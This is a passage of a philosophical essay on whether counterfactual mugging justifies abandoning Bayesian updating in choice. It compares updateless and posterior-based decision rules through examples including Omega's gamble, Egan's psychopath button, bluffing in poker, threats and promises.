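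In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, still treated the problem as unsolved. Its example is two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before seeing that the other has done the same. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the two conflict, but might then worry that the other would take advantage by demanding more.

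The Center studies ways of bargaining that leave all parties better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, they might keep their original demands but agree on a less destructive outcome in case the demands conflict. This would make a hasty commitment less damaging, unless the parties had already committed to something that rules out such an agreement.

### Committing from what one knows now

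Wyeth suggests that an agent could instead make commitments as she goes along, using everything she knows at the time. People on LessWrong call this proposal "Son of EDT", because an evidential decision theorist would switch to it if she could rewrite her own rule. Like a resolute chooser, an agent who follows it pays Omega only if she heard about the game before the toss. Wyeth thinks it is reasonable to ask only that she succeed in problems she anticipated.

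The proposal has some of the same difficulties. An agent who could rewrite herself at birth might do so while knowing almost nothing, which Wyeth compares to giving a newborn a screwdriver to modify itself with. The proposal also doesn't provide a tidy general theory, because what the agent ends up doing depends on the order in which she learns things and makes commitments.

An agent can also gain some advantages of updateless theories without these commitments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a Bayesian agent that treats itself as part of the world it is predicting, so its own act is evidence about what similar agents will do. It can therefore take its similarity to others into account, for instance by cooperating with a copy of itself, which is one of the aims of functional decision theory. But because it ranks acts by their future consequences, it would still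 refuse to pay after hearing "tails".

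## Whether one counterexample licenses giving up conditionalisation

The case for choosing by the prior in every problem usually starts from a single gamble. In 2010 LessWrong readers argued about how much one gamble can support, in the comments on Wei Dai's post *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*. Dai's examples of recent philosophical progress included the view that expected-utility maximisation with Bayesian updating is probably wrong or incomplete. A reader asked when updating is wrong. Someone answered that it is wrong in counterfactual mugging, and another comment called not updating "strictly superior" for decision-making because it lets an agent make decisions it otherwise couldn't. Some commenters were not convinced that updating fails even in that case, and one asked, if it does, "does that generalize to dropping it altogether?"

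Another participant thought that one can always design a thought experiment that makes it best not to update, and remembered Omega as rewarding only people who don't update. But in Nesov's game, Omega rewards anyone who would hand over the $100, including someone who has fully updated. Someone else in the comments insisted that Bayesian updating is always right and that the only question is how to approximate it efficiently.

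### What the gamble refutes

These people may disagree less than they seem to, because some are talking about belief and others about choice. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* also draws this distinction. The 2010 exchange conflates at least four claims, and if paying Omega is right, that has different implications for them.

| Claim | If an agent who is certain of tails should pay |
|---|---|
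| Always choose by the posterior | False |
| Choose by the posterior in most problems people meet | Unaffected |
| Never choose by the posterior, and use the prior every time | Compatible with the case, but the case alone doesn't support it |
| Always conditionalise one's credences | Unaffected |

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that conditionalisation is always rational. It supports a conclusion about other problems only if they share the feature that caused the trouble. In Omega's problem, the agent's act after tails affects her payoff after heads by more than it costs her. The dealer's original choice about the painting lacks this feature, so Omega's problem gives her no reason to choose differently. And the person who insisted that updating is always right could be correct about credences even if everyone should pay Omega.

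### The argument that the prior never does worse

The comment about decisions that updating rules out suggests an argument that doesn't depend on one case. Call the plan of conditionalising on whatever one observes, and then taking the best act by the posterior, π_post. It is one of the plans that an agent who chooses by the prior considers, so

max over all plans π of EU(π) ≥ EU(π_post).

The two sides of the inequality are equal in a separable problem, but in Nesov's game the left side is 4,950 and the right side is 0. Choosing by the prior therefore never does worse ex ante, and sometimes does better. The answer to the doubter's question would then be yes, at least for choice, because the inequality holds for every problem and the gamble is needed only to show that the two sides can differ.

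One can always build a case against a rule if the case may punish an agent for how she reasons, as with the "mind police" in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020). But if payoffs depend only on an agent's plan, no other rule can have a higher expected utility, by her prior, than choosing by that prior.

However, the same reasoning works after the evidence arrives. Let π* be the best plan. The acts open to the agent after she observes E include π*(E), the act that the plan prescribes, so

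max over acts a of EU(a given E) ≥ EU(π*(E) given E).

After tails the left side is 0 and the right side is −100. Choosing by the posterior never does worse ex post, and sometimes does better. Both inequalities are true because someone who maximises a quantity ends up with at least as much of it as someone who maximises something else. Neither establishes which quantity an agent should maximise. To derive a rule of choice from the first, its supporters have to assume that ex ante value is what counts even after the evidence is in, and people who refuse to pay deny that assumption.

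The argument also relies on the assumption that comparing plans takes no effort. If ten laboratories each report a pass or a fail, the dealer could receive 1,024 different sets of results. With two acts available after each set, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ plans, a number with 309 digits. A dealer who waits for the results compares two acts once. If the problem is separable, a planner can compare the two acts for each set of results separately, but that amounts to using the posterior to find the plan. If it isn't separable, she may have no shortcut.

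A third assumption is that the list of plans is complete. *Embedded Agency* points out that updateless choice only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations. When an agent thinks of a new possibility, as Alice did with crazy predictors, her old list may omit some of what she could do by revising her credences and choosing on the spot. Finally, the inequality evaluates plans with the same prior the agent used to select them, so an agent whose prior gives lizards too much weight will still pass her own test.

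### One bad verdict against each rule

If one bad verdict is enough to reject a rule, we must reject both choosing by the posterior, under which the agent refuses Omega, and choosing by the prior, under which she takes the box with the bomb. A participant in the 2010 discussion raised another awkward case for the prior. It replaces the $100 with the agent's own destruction, and the $10,000 with the creation of a hundred copies of her, too far away for anything she does to reach them. If she values each copy's life as much as her own, the plan to die after tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1 = 49.5 lives. The participant asked whether this version requires the same answer as the original. It does if she should carry out whichever plan has the highest expected utility.

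One could reply that the two bad verdicts are not equally bad, but each looks bad only by a certain standard. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes Yudkowsky and Soares as measuring the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. By that standard, refusing Omega is a mistake and burning in the left box is bad luck. MacAskill judges an act by what the agent is certain it will bring, which reverses both verdicts. So neither standard, applied consistently, produces a counterexample to the rule that goes with it.

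The real difficulty is for people who want to pay Omega and also avoid the bomb, which is probably a common combination, because they need a third rule. For instance, an agent might carry out the best plan unless doing so would cost her more than $1,000 in her actual situation. That rule gives both verdicts they want. But under it she would also have to refuse an Omega that asks for $1,001 and would have paid a billion, and it is hard to see what could justify that limit.

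Elsewhere in decision theory, a counterexample more often leads people to repair a theory than to abandon it. Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory tech report* mentions a dispute of this kind over causal decision theory, which Andy Egan challenged in 2007 and James Joyce proposed a way to fix in 2012. In Egan's best-known case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would rather live with them than die, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose he values success at 10 and dying at −100. If his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so causal decision theory seems to recommend it, even though deciding to press would convince him that he was about to die.

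Joyce answers that Paul has not finished deliberating. As he becomes inclined to press, his credence that he is a psychopath should rise, and pressing stops looking attractive once that credence reaches 10/110, or about 0.09. This repair keeps the formula for expected utility and only adds a requirement about which credences go into it. The requirement makes no difference when an agent's inclinations are not evidence about the state of the world, as in the dealer's case.

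A counterexample can also lead us to revise the test that the rule failed. In *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, Horowitz (2025) imagines choosing a pet from a green lizard, a red salamander and a spotted salamander. She likes to make other people's beliefs about her pet come true, so if you believe it is the red salamander or the spotted one, she picks that one, and if you stay neutral, she flips a coin. You learn that the pet is a salamander. Conditionalising gives you a credence of 0.5 in red, with a Brier score of 0.25. If you became certain of red instead, you would be right, and your score would be 0. So if a good plan is one that produces accurate beliefs when someone carries it out, conditionalising is a bad plan.

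Horowitz thinks that 0.5 is still the rational response, and she blames this way of judging plans instead of the rule. In her view conditionalisation is a bad plan but a good disposition, because we naturally judge a disposition by how likely red is *given a salamander*, ignoring the effects of having the belief. One might resist her verdict, since a person who became certain of red would know that the belief was true. But her case threatens conditionalisation much more directly than Omega's does, because the fault, if there is one, is in the credence itself. In both cases the result depends on the agent's response as well as on the state of the world. So if one can reasonably fault the standard of evaluation in her case, one can fault the ex ante standard in Omega's too.

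Some apparent violations of conditionalisation are not real ones. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves that, in the standard framework, an agent's preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if we can represent her as a Bayesian with her own view of how the signals arise. For example, a dealer with a prior of 0.5 might move only to 0.6 after a pass and 0.4 after a fail, although the laboratory advertises 80% accuracy. She may be conditionalising correctly but think the laboratory is right only 60% of the time. We can't represent a dealer with the same prior who would move to 0.6 after either result as a Bayesian, because a Bayesian's prior is an average of her possible posteriors. Nor can we represent someone who pays Omega as a Bayesian who half-doubts the announcement, because she also turns down the worthless ticket.

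### Deny, restrict, widen or abandon

A defender of choosing by the posterior can most easily respond by denying that the gamble is a counterexample. She may say that the agent could be Omega's simulation, and that this possibility makes paying best by the posterior, though Cooper and colleagues found that even adjusted self-locating beliefs can't do this for every problem. Or she may say that refusing is correct. Schwarz remarks that decisions rational in light of some information are often irrational in light of further information. He has in mind the traveller to Shangri-La, whose best plan looks wrong to her once she is on the road.

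The remark is true, but it explains less than it seems to. A plan already assigns an act to each thing the agent might learn, so learning one of those things is not usually a reason to depart from the plan. Someone who sets out for a shop and turns round on hearing that it has closed is not being inconsistent, because she never planned to go there *even if it was closed*. The agent who refuses Omega, however, departs from the best plan on learning something the plan provided for. Defending her requires arguing, as time-slice theorists do, that a plan can lose its authority in this way. That position is respectable, but it accepts both conditionalisation and choosing by the posterior, so anyone who holds it has no counterexample to generalise from.

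Those who think that she should pay can *restrict* the rule: choose by the posterior when the problem is separable, and leave the other problems to be settled separately. This has a good deal in its favour, since the practical and accuracy arguments for conditionalising all assume separability and so support nothing wider. It may seem useless in practice, because nobody can be certain that no one is predicting her. But small doubts do little harm. Write the value of a plan as

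EU(π) = V(π) + C(π),

where V is what the branches contribute separately and C is the effect of what the agent would do on one branch on her payoffs elsewhere. An agent who ignores C and chooses by the posterior gets the highest possible V. If C always lies between −ε and ε, her plan falls short of the best one by at most 2ε.

For example, suppose the dealer thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has predicted what she would do after a pass and will make her up to $50 richer or poorer after a fail, based on that prediction. C is then at most 50 cents in either direction, so ignoring it loses her at most a dollar of ex ante value on a plan worth $300. The bound doesn't justify ignoring C when C is large, as it is with Omega. It also doesn't help an agent who takes seriously the possibility of lizards that offer unlimited rewards. Like nearly every rule based on expected utility, a restricted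 rule needs either some limit on utilities or some licence to ignore far-fetched possibilities.

The restricted rule gives no advice about Omega, so we need a wider rule that agrees with it in separable problems. Ranking whole plans by the prior is an obvious candidate, but that agreement can't select it, because many other rules agree too. McClennen's resolute chooser and the agent who stays a year behind her evidence both do what the posterior recommends in every separable problem, but the first refuses to pay Omega and the second pays for a while. Comparing plan-ranking to relativity, which agrees with Newtonian physics about slow objects and corrects it about fast ones, therefore doesn't favour it over these rules. The verdict that the agent should pay once excludes some rules, but it doesn't settle whose prior to use or for how long.

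Dai has doubts about the theory he proposed. In a comment on *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, he says he doesn't know how to apply this family of theories to humans, who don't know their own source code, and that this makes him somewhat suspicious of treating agents as algorithms.

Widening a rule can also change what its prior means. According to *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), a Bayesian statistician's prior describes her beliefs, and she is dynamically consistent in any ordinary statistical decision problem. A minimax statistician, who picks the procedure with the best worst case, can achieve consistency by updating a *least favourable* prior, but that prior varies with the problem. In a textbook example, she estimates how often a coin lands heads, with a penalty equal to the squared error. Her least favourable prior is spread evenly over every possible bias if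 she will see four tosses, but concentrated around one half if she will see a hundred tosses of the same coin. This dependence on the number of tosses would be absurd in an opinion about the coin, but it is sensible in a tool for choosing a procedure. The prior that an updateless agent goes on using after tails also seems to be such a tool, which is one more reason not to read the wider rule as a replacement for conditionalising one's credences.

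The remaining response, which the doubter asked about in 2010, is to drop Bayesian updating altogether. For belief this would be a large sacrifice, and *Embedded Agency* gives one measure of it. Treat each hypothesis as an expert who makes predictions, and the prior as one's initial trust in each expert. Score predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A forecaster who conditionalises can then never fall behind an expert by more than −log of her initial trust in it, even if none of the experts is right. If she gave an expert 1/8, she falls at most three bits behind it, however long the series lasts. A forecaster who never updates has no such guarantee. If she keeps predicting 0.5 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, she falls behind an expert who predicts 0.9 by about half a bit per toss on average, or about 53 bits after a hundred tosses.

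Omega's gamble does not make up for that loss, because an agent can get the whole ex ante benefit of paying while still updating her credences on the evidence. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues for choosing among policies, but also says that conditioning on observations is usually the best policy.

### Bluffs, secrets, threats and promises

The benefit of a wider rule of choice depends on how often people face problems that aren't separable. *Achilles Heels* says that the main decision theories, including updateless ones, agree about most situations and tend to differ only in niche cases. This can be true even though a good deal of social life depends on what people would have done if things had gone otherwise, because a problem can fail to be separable without producing any conflict between the plan and the posterior.

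Bluffing is a good example. There is $100 in the pot, and a poker player has a winning hand half the time. She can bet $100 or give up, and her opponent can call or fold. He knows how often she bluffs. If she never bluffs, he folds whenever she bets, and she makes $50 on average. If she bets every losing hand, he calls, and she again makes $50. If she bets half her losing hands, she makes $75 on average whether he calls or folds. So what she would do with a bad hand affects what she earns with a good one. But if he calls half the time, a bluff is equally likely to win or lose $100, so after conditionalising on having a bad hand, she is indifferent between bluffing and giving up and can still do whichever the best plan prescribes.

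Keeping secrets creates a real conflict in Garrabrant's card game, but only because Alice and Bob play it once. Suppose they may play again, and Bob finds out after each game what her card was. Showing a low card saves Alice 25 cents now, but if it leads Bob to expect the same in future, it raises her expected loss in every later game from 25 cents to 50. If there is a fixed chance of another game after each one, she does better by staying silent whenever that chance is above one half, and she can work this out from her posterior alone. This argument fails if both know which game is the last. Bob will then expect her to show a low card in that game whatever she does earlier, so she gains nothing by staying silent in the game before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier game.

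Threats work in a similar way. Suppose a shopkeeper loses $50 whenever someone steals from her, and suing would cost her another $500 and recover nothing. Thieves strike on 1% of days if they expect her to sue and on 50% of days if they don't. Being ready to sue costs her an average of 0.01 × 550 = $5.50 a day, while not being ready costs her 0.5 × 50 = $25. After a theft, suing only loses her money that day. But if thieves notice what she does, suing saves her $19.50 a day from then on, which covers the $500 after 26 days. A shopkeeper who plans to stay in business can therefore sue for ordinary forward-looking reasons, but one who is retiring that evening can't, unless she has already signed something that obliges her to sue.

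*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* considers a blackmail victim in the retiring shopkeeper's position. The blackmailer has already released a computer virus, and the best policy is still to refuse to pay. The case tests updating only if the victim expects no more blackmailers, because a victim who expects more has an obvious reason to refuse anyway.

Conscience often leads people to keep promises when reputation can't. *Embedded Agency* uses the example of a job as a security guard to make a different point. The interviewer is an amazing judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if she could get away with it, so an applicant who would steal doesn't get the job. Once she is hired and alone with the valuables, stealing may be best by her posterior, but most people would feel guilty or fear the police. Guilt and fear change the payoffs,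 so honesty is already the better act, and we don't need a special theory of choice to justify it.

A conflict remains only if other people can foresee what the agent would do, her act has no later benefits that outweigh what she loses by it, and she had no chance to bind herself. People rarely meet all three conditions at once, though the stakes can be high when they do, as in Parfit's hitchhiker case. An agent whose source code others can read would meet the first condition far more often. But it might also find it easier to bind itself, if it can rewrite that code before anyone reads it.
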